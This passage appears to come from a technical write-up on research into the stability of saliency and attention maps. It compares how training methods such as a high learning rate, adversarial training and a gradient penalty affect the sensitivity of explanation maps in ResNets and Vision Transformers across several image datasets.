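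Adversarial training was also at a disadvantage, because its budget on the ResNet-50 was only 0.0001, on inputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Even if that limit applied to each value separately, it would allow changes of less than a hundredth of a brightness step, with a total length of about 0.04, while the attack on the maps allowed a length of 1. The result of 0.21 is therefore weak evidence about adversarial training at the budgets people normally use.

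On other datasets the ranking changes. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the high learning rate lowered the plain gradient's sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training lowered it to 0.18. The gradient penalty raised it to 0.57 and sharpness-aware minimisation raised it to 0.45. The high learning rate also raised the sensitivity of two other maps on that network, from 0.11 to 0.14 for integrated gradients and from 0.06 to 0.13 for DeepLIFT. On STL10, every method lowered the sensitivity of a ResNet-34's plain gradient, to between 0.14 and 0.20.

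The comparison covers stability, accuracy and the computation needed for training, but not faithfulness. Higher accuracy does not show that a network's gradient explains its decisions any better.

### What carries over to Vision Transformers

The ViT-B/16 had much less room to improve, and replacing its ReLU with the usual GELU helped as much as the high learning rate did. Mehrpanah and colleagues didn't test the high rate in a network with both GELU and ordinary softmax attention, so their results don't show whether a standard Vision Transformer would benefit from it.

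Results for small Transformers were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the high learning rate lowered the plain gradient's sensitivity from 0.29 to 0.15, the lowest of any method. On STL10, it lowered sensitivity only from 0.69 to 0.65, while adversarial training reached 0.52.

Attention-based maps respond differently because of how softmax divides up the attention. On Imagenette, the gradient penalty was one of the best methods for gradient maps, but it raised the sensitivity of raw attention from 0.14 to 0.23 and of rollout from 0.12 to 0.30. A Transformer trained this way would therefore produce a less stable rollout map than one trained normally.

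Adversarial training was safer for attention, though the gains were small. The table compares ordinary and adversarially trained Transformers with softmax attention.

| Map | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, adversarial | STL10, ordinary | STL10, adversarial | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
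| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.91 |

On Imagenette, the adversarially trained network's average attention entropy was 5.27, which is the maximum to two decimal places. Its attention maps may be steadier simply because they are almost flat. On CIFAR-10, the maps still changed drastically under attack, and raw attention became slightly less stable. The training budgets were again very small (0.001 on Imagenette and STL10, 0.01 on CIFAR-10), so a Transformer trained against stronger attacks could behave differently.
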